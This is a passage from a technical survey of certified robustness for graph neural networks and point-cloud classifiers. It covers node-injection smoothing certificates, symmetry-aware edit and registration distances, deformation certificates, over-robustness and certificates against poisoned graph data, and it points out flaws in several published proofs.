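Edge deletion can also cut off nodes that an attacker adds, but the required noise grows quickly with the number of edges. If the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.9, all 50 edges of ten injected nodes disappear in only 0.5% of samples. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, therefore also delete each node, together with its edges, with probability $p_n$. If $p_e$ is the probability of deleting an edge, $\rho$ injected nodes with $\tau$ edges each lose all their edges with probability at least

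$$\tilde p = \Big(p_n + (1-p_n)(p_e+p_n-p_e p_n)^\tau\Big)^\rho.$$

The first term covers deletion of the injected node. The second covers the case where the node survives but loses every edge, because the noise deletes either the edge or the node at its other end. With $p_n = p_e = 0.9$, ten nodes with five edges each lose all their edges in 95% of samples.

The published theorem certifies a prediction if its lead is greater than $1/\tilde p - 1$, but this condition is unsound. For example, let $p_n = 0.3$ and $p_e = 0.5$, and let the attacker connect one injected node to a target with very many neighbours. Suppose the network returns label A if the target has at least one original neighbour and no injected one, and label B otherwise. On the clean graph, A receives about 70% of the vote, because the noise deletes the target in the other 30% of samples. Since $\tilde p = 0.755$, the theorem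 requires a lead of 0.32, so it certifies this prediction, whose lead is 0.40. After the attack, A's share falls to $0.7 \times 0.65 = 0.455$, and the prediction changes to B.

The proof assumes that the samples without injected edges resemble ordinary noisy copies of the clean graph. But deleting the target is one way to remove an injected edge, so the target is missing more often in these samples. Requiring a lead of $2(1-\tilde p)$ repairs the certificate, since the injected nodes can affect at most a fraction $1-\tilde p$ of the votes. In the example this is 0.49, so the prediction is no longer certified. Both conditions require $\tilde p > 1/2$, so the largest budget for a unanimous vote stays the same, but predictions with smaller leads can lose their certificates.

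Lai and colleagues report 35% certified accuracy against ten injected nodes with up to five edges each. A variant for poisoning, in which isolated nodes do not vote, reached 55%. To cover poisoning, the method trains a new network on each of 1,000 random graphs. Both proofs use the faulty assumption, so both accuracy figures may be too high. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) is a more recent work on poisoning attacks.

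### A collective certificate for injected nodes

In 2024, Lai and colleagues combined the same noise with the message-interception argument, which does not have this fault. A message from an injected node crosses one edge with probability at most $s = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of one-step and two-step paths from injected nodes to target $v$, and $c_v$ is the lead of its predicted label, a two-layer network can lose the prediction only if

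$$1-(1-s)^{N_1}(1-s^2)^{N_2} \ge c_v/2.$$

With $p_e = 0.9$, $p_n = 0.8$ and a lead of 0.9, breaking a target through direct edges alone takes 30 edges. An attacker with 140 nodes and four edges per node has 560 edges, enough to break 18 such targets.

Computing the collective certificate requires finding the edges that break as many targets as possible. Taking logarithms makes the condition linear in $N_1$ and $N_2$, but $N_2$ contains products of the attacker's choices. For instance, a message that travels from one injected node through another requires both edges. The problem is therefore a quadratic programme with binary variables, which is NP-hard.

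The first relaxation replaces every product with a new variable. The second records only how many other injected nodes each injected node links to, so it needs far fewer variables. With 160 injected nodes, the first took about 1,000 seconds and the second less than 90.

The table shows the share of 100 correctly classified targets that each method certified on Citeseer, with up to four edges per injected node. The separate certificates use the faulty theorem.

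| Noise | Injected nodes | Separate | First relaxation | Second relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_e=0.9$, $p_n=0.8$ | 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| | 50 | 0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| | 140 | 0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |
| $p_e=0.7$, $p_n=0.9$ | 20 | 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| | 50 | 99.0% | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| | 140 | 0% | 45.2% | 71.8% |

A simpler argument gives a stronger result for the second noise setting. With $p_n = 0.9$, the noise removes all of the target's edges in 90% of samples. Injected nodes cannot affect these votes, so a lead above 0.2 protects the prediction against any number of injected nodes with any number of edges. The separate certificate for 50 nodes required a lead of 0.78, which 99% of targets had, so these targets are safe from every injection attack. The collective certificate covers only 71.8% at 140 nodes. Its bound is loose because it leaves out the chance that the noise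 deletes the target itself.

As with AGNNCert on citation networks, this robustness comes from making little use of the graph. At this noise level, a Citeseer node with the average number of neighbours keeps any of them in only about 1% of samples. However, Lai and colleagues excluded noise settings that made the model less accurate than a network without edges.

### Deep networks, hubs and global attention

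Locality helps less as networks get deeper. A six-layer GCN on Citeseer uses most or all of the graph for each prediction, so collective certificates based on receptive fields gain little. Localized smoothing still raised the certified budgets of such a network by at least 50% in some settings when the attacker deleted attributes. When the attacker added attributes, some classifiers smoothed with equal noise everywhere had larger certified budgets than those using localized smoothing.

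Hubs cause a similar problem even in shallow networks. If one node is linked to all others, a flip at that node can affect every prediction, and a collective certificate may be no stronger than separate ones. Hubs also weaken message interception because they give messages many paths to the target. In the earlier setting with $p_d=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$, an attacked node two steps away has a $\Delta_w$ of 0.098 with one path to the target. With ten paths through different neighbours, its bound rises to 0.206, the same as for an attack on the target itself.

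In a network with global attention, every node can receive information directly from every other, so each receptive field covers the whole graph, and deleting edges does not block messages sent through the attention layer. Masking attributes still works, but the distance between nodes no longer adds protection. Localized smoothing remains valid for these networks, but it is likely to help only if each prediction depends mainly on a small part of the graph that the designer can identify in advance.

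## What permutation and rotation symmetry add to a guarantee

Renumbering a graph's nodes can change almost every entry of its adjacency matrix without changing the graph's structure. For example, a path of four nodes has the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. If an attacker deletes all three and inserts the three missing edges, 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, the result is another path, 3–1–4–2. The attacker has flipped all six possible edges, the largest l0 distance between two graphs of this size, but the graphs are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in how their nodes are numbered. Deleting only the edge 2–3 flips just one edge, but it splits the path in two, so the result is not isomorphic to the original.

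The labels have to follow the renumbering. For example, a classifier might label each node of a four-node path as an end or a middle node. If nodes 1 and 4 are the ends before renumbering and nodes 2 and 3 are the ends after, keeping the same label for each number would make all four labels wrong. A good definition of robustness therefore cannot simply require the output to stay constant.

### A distance that ignores numbering and position

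Schuchardt and colleagues define robustness for such tasks by changing the distance between inputs. Let $d$ be an ordinary distance, such as the l0 or l2 distance, and let $g$ be any transformation under which the task is symmetric, such as a renumbering or a rotation. Applying $g$ to both inputs must leave $d$ unchanged. The new distance $\hat d$ has to meet three requirements:

1. Transforming the attacked input makes no difference, so $\hat d(x, g\cdot x') = \hat d(x,x')$ for every $g$.
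2. Inputs that were close stay close, so $\hat d(x,x') \le d(x,x')$.
3. Among all functions with these two properties, $\hat d$ is the largest. (Otherwise a function that is zero everywhere would qualify.)

Exactly one function meets all three, the action-induced distance:

$$\hat d(x,x') = \min_g\, d(x,\, g\cdot x').$$

The first two requirements together give $\hat d(x,x') = \hat d(x,g\cdot x') \le d(x,g\cdot x')$ for every $g$, so no valid function can exceed the minimum of $d(x,g\cdot x')$ over $g$, and this minimum is itself valid.

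Minimising the l2 distance between two point clouds over all reorderings of the points gives the correspondence distance. Minimising over rotations and translations as well gives the registration distance, named after the task of aligning two scans of the same object. Minimising the l0 distance between two graphs over all renumberings of the nodes gives the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edges that must be inserted or deleted to make the graphs isomorphic. This distance is 0 for the two paths. This version keeps the number of nodes fixed, whereas edit distance certificates for text, such as those in *AdaptDel* (2025), also cover sequences of different lengths.

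A cloud of three points in a plane shows how the distances differ. Its original rows are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. An attacker moves the last point to $(0,2.1)$, reorders the points as second, third, first, and then rotates the cloud by 90° around the origin.

| Attacked cloud | l2 distance | Correspondence distance | Registration distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moved | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
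| Also reordered | 3.23 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Also turned by 90° | 3.82 | 2.53 | 0.08 |

The registration distance is slightly below 0.10 because shifting and turning the attacked cloud a little spreads the error over all three points.

### Why an ordinary certificate is enough

Under the new definition, a prediction $f(x)$ is robust if it agrees with the prediction for every $g\cdot x'$ with $d(x,x') \le \varepsilon$, once the effect of $g$ on the output has been undone. For the paths, undoing $g$ means moving each label back to the node's old number. If the model is equivariant, then $f(g\cdot x') = g\cdot f(x')$, and therefore

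$$g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x') = g^{-1}\cdot g\cdot f(x') = f(x').$$

The transformation cancels, leaving the ordinary condition that $f(x')$ agrees with $f(x)$ for every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. An ordinary certificate for an equivariant model therefore also holds for the action-induced distance, with the same radius.

Suppose a classifier has a certified l2 radius of 0.256 for the three-point cloud. With no known symmetry, the certificate covers only the first row of the table. If the classifier is permutation-invariant, the certificate also covers the second row, and if the classifier is rotation-invariant as well, it covers the third. Smoothed PointNet and DGCNN are not rotation-invariant, so their radii of up to 0.8 are correspondence distances but not registration distances.

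The proof does not require computing the new distance. Deciding whether two graphs are within a given edit distance is NP-hard, so a user may have a valid certificate for an edit distance of 5 and still be unable to tell whether it covers a particular graph. The corresponding problems for point clouds are easier. Finding the best reordering is an assignment problem, which can be solved quickly, and finding the best rotation for points in a known order takes only one singular value decomposition, which is also fast.

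The converse also holds, so an equivariant model that has no ordinary certificate at some radius has none at that radius under the new distance either. Symmetry lets a certificate cover more inputs, but does not let it tolerate larger changes of shape or structure. The extra coverage matters most when nodes have no fixed identity, as in molecules, where two programs may number the same atoms differently.

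### Which kinds of smoothing keep the symmetry

Smoothing an equivariant base network does not always produce an equivariant model. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that it does if adding noise to a transformed input gives the same distribution as transforming the noisy input, and the rule that combines the network's outputs on noisy inputs is also equivariant.

| Noise or combination rule | Symmetries it keeps |
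|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, equal in all coordinates | Reordering, rotation, reflection, translation |
| Uniform or Laplace noise in each coordinate | Reordering, translation |
| Random flips of edges and attributes | Renumbering of nodes |
| Majority vote for each label | Reordering of the labels |
| Mean of the outputs | Reordering, and any linear map plus a shift |
| Median of each output coordinate | Reordering, and scaling or shifting of single coordinates |
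| Centre of the smallest ball that contains half of the outputs | Any transformation that preserves distances |

Uniform noise does not preserve rotation symmetry because it spreads a point in the plane over a square with horizontal and vertical sides. Rotating the cloud by 45° moves the point, but the square around it keeps its orientation. Laplace noise has the same problem.

The median fails for a similar reason. If a third of the noisy outputs are at $(1,0)$, a third at $(0,1)$ and a third at $(0,0)$, the median of each coordinate gives $(0,0)$. Rotating the outputs by 45° moves them to $(0.71,0.71)$, $(-0.71,0.71)$ and $(0,0)$. The coordinate medians then give $(0,0.71)$, whereas rotating the original median would leave it at $(0,0)$.

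GNNCert and AGNNCert hash node numbers, which breaks permutation symmetry, so their certificates do not extend to graph edit distance. The rewiring step of Lai and colleagues keeps the symmetry because it depends on the features and edges of a pair of nodes, not their numbers. Localized smoothing keeps it only if each node retains its noise level when the nodes are renumbered.

### Forces on atoms

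Schuchardt and colleagues tested the framework on predicting the force on each atom in a molecule from the atoms' positions. Rotating the molecule should rotate every force vector with it. They used DimeNet++, a network with this symmetry, and trained a separate model for each of the eight molecules in the MD17 dataset, using 1,000 configurations per molecule. They smoothed each model with Gaussian noise and the smallest-ball rule. The certificate is an upper bound on how far the predicted forces can move, averaged over the atoms.

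With noise of 1 femtometre (0.00001 ångström) and changes of up to 2 femtometres in registration distance, the average bounds were 2 to 13 times smaller than the average test errors, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. An attack of this size therefore adds little to the model's existing error. But the guarantee covers only tiny changes, since a carbon-hydrogen bond is about 1.1 ångström long, over 50,000 times the largest change covered.

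More noise allows larger changes, but the bounds on the forces grew roughly in proportion. If they grow exactly in proportion, noise of 100 femtometres would give bounds about 8 to 50 times larger than the test errors, while still covering changes of only a few thousandths of an ångström. Schuchardt and colleagues present the result mainly as protection against measurement errors and errors from earlier steps of a simulation. At this scale, the result is more convincing for simulation errors than for measurement errors.

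Accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. SphereNet, another network with the right symmetry, was more accurate than the older SchNet, but its average bounds at 2 femtometres were 0.35 to 1.61 kcal/mol/Å, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet.

### Edit costs on Cora-ML

For graphs, the edit distance can charge different costs for insertions and deletions. On Cora-ML, Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed a two-layer GCN by adding edges with probability 0.001 and deleting them with probability 0.8. A higher cost for insertions significantly raised certified accuracy at the same total budget, whereas a higher cost for deletions had almost no effect. (Certified accuracy here counts nodes whose correct labels also follow any renumbering.)

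They conclude that insertions are much more effective than deletions at changing predictions. The smoothing results alone are weak evidence for this, because the noise treats the two differently. With a million samples that all give the same prediction and an error probability of 1%, as in the experiment, smoothing with this noise can certify up to 52 deletions but only 12 insertions, whatever the network. Weighting deletions more heavily cannot raise the limit of 12 insertions.

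Certificates without noise provide better evidence. For PageRank models with a separate budget at each node, raising the insertion cost from 1 to 4 almost tripled certified accuracy in some settings on Cora-ML and Citeseer. Raising the deletion cost by the same factor added at most 2.9 percentage points on Citeseer. The deterministic certificates with unequal costs showed the same pattern for attributes, except for interval bounds, where neither cost mattered. Those bounds reached a maximum edit distance of only 10 on Cora-ML, compared with over 50 for the dual bound, so they were probably too loose to show a difference.

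### Using the symmetry inside the proof

Schuchardt and Günnemann had already studied the special case of invariant point cloud classifiers, whose label should not change when the cloud is transformed, in 2022. Their simpler method, the orbit-based certificate, enlarges a set that has already been certified. The orbit of a cloud is the set of all its transformed copies. If an invariant classifier gives the same label to every cloud in a ball around $X$, it must also give that label to every cloud in their orbits.

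For translations, this amounts to subtracting the average movement. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average displacement of the points and $r$ the ordinary certified radius. The certificate covers every change $\Delta$ for which

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|\Delta_i - \bar\Delta\|_2^2} < r.$$

If all 1,024 points move by 0.1 in the same direction, the $\ell_2$ norm of the displacement is 3.2, but the left-hand side is 0. For rotations, one rotates the attacked cloud to fit the original as closely as possible and then compares the remaining distance with $r$.

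The other method uses the invariance in the proof itself. The ordinary Gaussian certificate protects against the worst base classifier with a given vote, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. That classifier is not rotation-invariant, so it is too pessimistic for a network that is. An invariant classifier has to give a whole orbit the same label, so Schuchardt and Günnemann apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to orbits instead of single clouds. For rotations and noise around $X$, the density of the orbit of $Z$ contains an average over all rotations $t$,

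$$\beta_X(Z) = \int \exp\!\big(\langle t\cdot Z,\, X\rangle/\sigma^2\big)\,dt,$$

The density also has a factor that depends only on $Z$, so it is the same under noise around $X$ and around the attacked cloud $X'$ and cancels in the ratio of the two densities. The worst invariant classifier assigns the predicted label to the orbits with the lowest ratios $\beta_{X'}(Z)/\beta_X(Z)$. The resulting certificate is tight when only the vote and the invariance are known.

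For translations, the tight certificate is identical to the orbit-based one. For rotations, it is strictly stronger unless the attacked cloud is an exact rotation of the original or the vote is exactly 0 or 1. Computing it for rotations requires additional random samples, but these do not require running the network, and 100,000 of them take less than a second in two dimensions.

### When the tight certificate helps

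The gain depends on how large the cloud is relative to the noise. Suppose a two-dimensional cloud has a coordinate matrix of norm 0.01, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the predicted class receives 80% of the vote. If the attacker enlarges the cloud without rotating it, the orbit-based certificate has no rotation to remove. Both it and the ordinary certificate then cover perturbations of norm up to about 0.4, while the tight certificate covers them up to 0.73.

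Rotation invariance increases the certified radius because it changes the shape of the worst-case region. Without it, that region is a half-plane with its boundary 0.84σ from the cloud, so a shift of 0.84σ reduces the vote to one half. The output of a rotation-invariant classifier can't depend on direction, so for such a tiny cloud the worst-case region is a disc around the origin. The disc needs a radius of 1.79σ to contain 80% of the noise, and the noise has to shift by 1.46σ, or 0.73, before half of it falls outside.

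When a cloud's norm is large relative to the noise, the noise hardly obscures its orientation and the curved boundary is almost flat on the scale of the noise, so the two certificates nearly coincide. Real clouds are in this range, with average test-set norms of 10.67 for MNIST digits converted to two-dimensional points and 19.17 for ModelNet40. Both are far larger than any noise level at which the networks stayed more than 50% accurate.

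To test this, Schuchardt and Günnemann built rotation-invariant versions of PointNet and DGCNN. They centred each cloud, aligned it with its principal axes, ran the network on every pose this alignment allows and averaged the class scores. They then added a random perturbation of length 0.1 to each test cloud, rotated it by up to 10°, and counted how often the smoothed prediction, using smoothing noise of 0.1, was both correct and certified.

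The share of cases the ordinary certificate covered fell almost to zero at a rotation of 2°. A turn of 2° moves an average MNIST cloud by 0.37 and an average ModelNet40 cloud by roughly 0.5, but noise of 0.1 with 10,000 samples cannot certify more than 0.32. With either invariance-aware certificate, the share stayed nearly constant up to 10°. The tight certificate's sampled lower bound certified no case that the orbit-based certificate had missed, so the simpler orbit-based method is sufficient for clouds of realistic size.

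### The task and the model must both have the symmetry

A distance that ignores rotations is wrong for handwritten digits, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A rotation-invariant classifier would give both the same label, and its certificate would correctly prove this, but one of the labels would be wrong. The right symmetry has to come from knowledge of the task, because it can't be determined from the network or the proof, and it may be narrower than it first appears. For example, mirror images of a molecule can have different effects in the body, so a model of drug effects should ignore rotations but not reflections.

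The model's symmetry also has to be exact. PointNet's alignment networks are meant to bring objects into a standard pose, but they aren't guaranteed to cancel a rotation completely, so a certificate for PointNet does not extend to rotated clouds. Training on rotated examples doesn't guarantee exact symmetry either. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) reports experiments with image operators in which trained networks that were equivariant by construction passed symmetry checks to machine precision. Trained networks without this constraint had errors of 1.5 to 1.8 for rotations and reflections, where exact symmetry gives 0.

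The alignment step may fail to be invariant for an object such as a round vase, whose principal axes are not unique. Exact ties between axes have probability zero once Gaussian noise has moved the points, so they do not affect the votes, and the ideal smoothed classifier is still exactly invariant.

### Whether equivariant layers enlarge the certified margin

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that equivariant layers lead to larger certified radii. They use CLEVER, which divides the margin by an estimate of its steepest slope near the input. Because this estimate comes from samples, the resulting radius is not a certificate, even for an ordinary network.

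The paper's main theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the margin is equally steep at every rotated copy of an input. This is correct, but it only means that the copies are equally robust, which the orbit argument already implies. The theorem does not compare equivariant networks with other networks. A classifier that gives one label to points within 0.5 of the origin and another to points farther away is rotation-invariant, but a point at distance 0.499 is only 0.001 from the decision boundary.

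The last step of the proof is also unsound, because it replaces the steepest slope in a neighbourhood with the slope at the input. Suppose the margin is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the distance from the origin. At $\rho=0.5$ the margin is 0.75 and the slope is 1, so the formula gives a radius of 0.75, but the margin reaches zero only 0.5 away, at $\rho=1$.

The same function, $1-\rho^2$, is a counterexample to another theorem, that the gradient changes far more when the input leaves its orbit than when it moves along it. The gradient of this function changes by twice the length of the step in every direction. Even if the theorem were true, it would not help much, because an attacker can move the input off its orbit.

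The experiments measure accuracy under known attacks, which gives only upper bounds on robustness, and they use small images rather than point clouds or graphs. On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network equivariant to quarter turns kept 65.0% accuracy under a standard iterative attack with a budget of 0.01, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary network trained on attacked images. At a budget of 0.05, the two networks kept 37.8% and 42.1%. The design that Wang and colleagues recommend for attacks on clean images combines equivariant and ordinary layers, so their theorems do not apply to it. On images that were also blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, that design averaged 3.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network.

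## What the guarantees leave out for shapes and graphs

A sound certificate proves that a prediction stays constant over a stated set of inputs, but not that it should stay constant there or that the set matches the changes that occur in practice.

### Predictions that ought to change

In a sparse graph, a few edges may provide most of the evidence about a node's class, so changing them can change which class is most likely, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated random graphs for which the most likely class can be calculated exactly, and measured how often an allowed attack changes it.

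Each node in these graphs belongs to one of two equally likely classes. Two nodes of the same class link with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, each node therefore has about four neighbours, roughly as in Cora, most of them in its own class. The features scatter around a different mean for each class, and $K$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

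Suppose a new node has two neighbours, both in class A. Each neighbour in A multiplies the odds of A by $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$, and each neighbour in B divides them by 4.2. With $K=1$, typical features of an A node multiply the odds by about 1.65, so the odds are $4.2^2 \times 1.65$, or about 29 to 1 in favour of A. If an attacker links the node to three nodes in B, the odds fall to 0.39 to 1, and B is now more likely, with probability 72%. A certificate for three insertions at this node would prove that the classifier still predicts A.

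Gosch and colleagues call a classifier over-robust at a node if it classifies the node correctly on the clean graph but keeps the same prediction on some allowed graph where the node's most likely class has changed. The table shows how often such graphs exist when the attacker links a node only to nodes of the other class.

| Edges added | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
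| 3 | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Two more than the node's degree | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |
| Best possible accuracy without edges | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |

To measure over-robustness, they count how many changes a classifier withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree and average over the nodes. Call the result $R$, and let $R_{\text{same}}$ be the same average when only changes that preserve the most likely class count. The over-robust share is

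$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{same}}}{R}.$$

If a classifier withstands five insertions at the node in the example, its robustness there is $5/2$. Only two insertions preserve the class, so $R_{\text{same}}$ is $2/2$ and the over-robust share is 60%.

For a GCN at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness. All the graph networks tested came close to the maximum, reached by a network that ignores the edges. The GCN's figure depends on the attack, because a weak attack makes a network appear more robust, and with Nettack it was 11.4%.

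Real graphs have no known formula for the most likely class, but on Cora-ML a GCN's predictions at nodes with a single neighbour typically withstood more than ten edge changes. This matters for certificates with large budgets. The rewired classifier of Lai and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 71.2% for 20 insertions on the same dataset, where the average node has fewer than six neighbours. Robustness to that many insertions is desirable if a paper's words nearly determine its subject, as the features do at $K=5$, but not if the citations are essential for identifying it.

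One remedy is to use the known labels of nearby nodes. Gosch and colleagues combined a GCN with label propagation, which reduced over-robustness at $K=0.5$ from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. They also proved that, for a newly added node, the most accurate classifier has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples by their definitions, so avoiding both kinds of example does not require lowering accuracy.

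A more basic objection is that the measure treats the attacker's edges as if they had arisen naturally. If someone falsifies a citation database, the papers' subjects don't change, so the old labels remain correct and a large certified budget is desirable. But if a fraudster takes over an honest user's account and links it to accomplices, the new edges are real evidence of fraud, and the label should change.

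### Large deformations outside the ball

Rotating a chair by 30° doesn't change its class, but it moves the point cloud far outside any certified l2 ball. If 1,024 points lie at a typical distance of 0.5 from the axis, the l2 displacement is about 8.3, ten times the largest certified radius for smoothed PointNet and DGCNN. Exactly rotation-invariant networks solve this for rotations, but twisting or tapering would require a different construction.

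Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, add noise to the parameter of the deformation instead of the coordinates. For rotations about the vertical axis, their smoothed classifier turns the cloud by random angles and returns the most likely label. Turning a cloud by $\alpha$ and then by $\epsilon$ is the same as turning it once by $\alpha+\epsilon$, so the attack only shifts the centre of the noise. The usual Gaussian argument then gives a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in degrees, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ is the probability of the most likely label. With $\sigma = 20°$ and $p = 0.9$, the certificate covers rotations of up to 25.6°. Twisting and shearing along a fixed axis have the same additive property.

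Tapering does not. It multiplies the horizontal coordinates of a point at height $z$ by $1+\theta z$, and two tapers in a row give

$$(1+\alpha z)(1+\beta z) = 1 + (\alpha+\beta)z + \alpha\beta z^2,$$

which is no longer a taper. For tapers and for rotations about arbitrary axes, TPC returns to Gaussian noise on the coordinates and computes ordinary l2 certificates at a grid of parameter values. If the certified balls overlap enough to contain every deformed cloud in between, the prediction is constant over the whole range. For $N$ points in a unit ball and tapers between $-R$ and $R$, a grid of $M$ steps leaves no cloud farther than $R\sqrt{N}/(2M)$ from a grid point. With $N=64$, $R=0.2$ and $M=8$, this distance is 0.1, so a radius of 0.1 at each of nine grid points is enough.

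The table shows certified accuracies on ModelNet40 for PointNets with 64 points. Chu and colleagues calculated the figures for 3DCertify, a layer-by-layer verifier by Lorenz and colleagues, from its published results.

| Deformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Rotation, any axis | up to 10° | 69.2% | – |
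| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Twist | ±180° | 64.3% | – |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
| Twist, taper and rotation together | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 63.1% | 4.6% |

For rotations of ±3° and clouds of 1,024 points, TPC reached 90.5%, compared with 32.3% for 3DCertify. The advantage of smoothing grows with the size of the cloud. Part of the difference comes from training, because Chu and colleagues trained their networks on randomly deformed clouds. Their certificates also apply to a smoothed classifier, not the network itself.

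*3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022) also smooths over deformation parameters, and compares four networks on clouds of 1,024 points. Training strongly affected the certified radius. A PointNet trained on rotated ModelNet40 objects had an average certified radius of 151° for rotations about the vertical axis, while CurveNet, a more accurate network trained without rotations, averaged 44°. PointNet's average fell to 17° on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, where it was also trained without rotations.

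For half of the ten deformations in that comparison, the reported radii are not certificates against an attacker who submits a deformed cloud. 3DeformRS uses the additive argument for all of them, including tapers, general affine maps and rotations about several axes. The argument proves that the label stays the same when the centre of the parameter noise moves. But an attacker submits a cloud that is already deformed, and the classifier then deforms it again. A taper of 0.2 followed by another taper of 0.2 stretches a point at height 1 by a factor of 1.44, whereas the proof assumes 1.4.

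A valid deformation certificate does not cover arbitrary noise. Rotations about one axis vary a single parameter, whereas a cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and moving one point slightly produces a cloud that no such rotation can. When Pérez and colleagues added independent noise to every coordinate of the ModelNet40 clouds, the average certified l2 radius was 0.07 to 0.10 for the four networks. A change of length 0.10 spread evenly over 1,024 points moves each one by about 0.003. None of the networks was trained on noisy clouds, and training them that way would probably increase the radius.

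The grid method also covers a small amount of noise on top of a deformation. If the radius at every grid point is 0.15 and no tapered cloud is farther than 0.1 from the grid, the remaining 0.05 covers additional movement of the points up to that distance. The number of points still has to stay the same, but it can change when a real object turns in front of a scanner, because some surfaces become hidden and others exposed.

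### Inputs that cannot occur

A laser scanner measures the distance to a surface along each beam, so a false echo moves a point along its beam. An l2 ball also lets every point move sideways, so it contains clouds that the scanner could never record. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises standard attacks for ignoring the physics of the sensor and the sparsity of its data. The detector's first processing steps often filter out the noise these attacks produce. Graph budgets also allow impossible inputs. An edge budget for a citation network, for instance, normally allows a paper from 1990 to cite one from 2005.

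Including impossible inputs makes a certificate pessimistic, since a procedure may fail to certify a prediction because of an attack that nobody could carry out. The certificate is still sound, because a proof that holds for the whole set also holds for the realistic inputs in it.

For layer-by-layer bounds, the possible gain is easy to estimate. Let $a_i$ be the vector of coefficients for point $i$ in the linear bound on the margin, and let $r_i$ be the direction of its beam. Under a total l2 budget $\varepsilon$, the largest drop in the bound is

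$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|a_i\|_2^2} \;\text{ for free movement,} \qquad \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i^\top r_i)^2} \;\text{ along the beams.}$$

If the coefficient vectors have no preferred direction relative to the beams, the second sum is about a third of the first, so the same linear bound would certify a radius about 1.73 times as large. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing would not certify a larger radius, because its radius depends only on the length of the change. To do so, it would have to add noise along the beams, which might also make the votes more consistent by disturbing the shape less.

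The first difficulty is describing the feasible set. Some attacks on graphs, including Nettack, preserve the degree distribution so that the changes look natural. But Gosch and colleagues point out that this constraint still allows an attacker to rewire the whole graph. Replacing the edges $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$ leaves every degree unchanged, and repeating such swaps can give almost every node new neighbours.

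The feasible set of realistic scans is also not convex. For example, the point-by-point average of two scans of a chair, one facing left and one facing right, is not a scan of a chair. A convex relaxation would therefore readmit many impossible clouds. With smoothing, one could try to discard noisy copies that no sensor could produce, but the lack of convexity leads to the problem that Khilji and colleagues found with filtered votes.

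Finally, if the set is too narrow, the certificate does not cover attacks that its designers overlooked. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid unrealistic inputs by using a driving simulator to generate the camera images and laser scans of a car at different angles. They simulate angles 0.1° apart and assume that, between two neighbouring angles, the input never changes by more than it does at the ends of the interval. They checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it. It could fail if a beam hits a distant wall at both ends of an interval and the car's side mirror in between, because the point would jump several metres and back.

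### Poisoned training data

An evasion certificate assumes that the trained weights are fixed. This assumption is often doubtful in node classification because the training and test nodes belong to the same graph. An attacker who adds an edge before training changes both the weights and the test input.

PGNNCert, Li and colleagues' method for poisoned graphs, uses the same divisions as AGNNCert but trains a separate network on each subgraph, so 50 subgraphs produce 50 networks and 50 votes. An edge change in the edge-centric division or an injected node in the node-centric one affects only one network, just as it affects only one vote in AGNNCert. An edge change in the node-centric division can affect two networks, because the edge's two directions may fall into different subgraphs.

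On Cora-ML, Li and colleagues report 58.8% certified accuracy for node-centric division with a budget of 25, which corresponds to 25 injected nodes or 12 edge changes. Without an attack, the voting classifier was 68% accurate, compared with 73% for an ordinary GCN. On PROTEINS, where the task is to classify whole graphs, edge-centric voting had a certified accuracy of 51.8% against five poisoned edges and 26.0% against ten. An earlier method, which trains each network on a random sample of the training graphs, had certified accuracies of 20.5% and 0%.

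PGNNCert has the same weakness as AGNNCert when an attacker changes attributes. For node classification, all 50 networks train on the same labelled nodes, so changing the attributes of one labelled node can change every network. The printed theorem for the edge-centric division counts only that node's edges, so it counts no change if the node has no edges. The guarantee can hold for attribute changes only if the attacker cannot alter labelled nodes or the target. For whole graphs, however, PGNNCert removes isolated nodes from each subgraph, which closes the gap they left in AGNNCert's edge-centric division.

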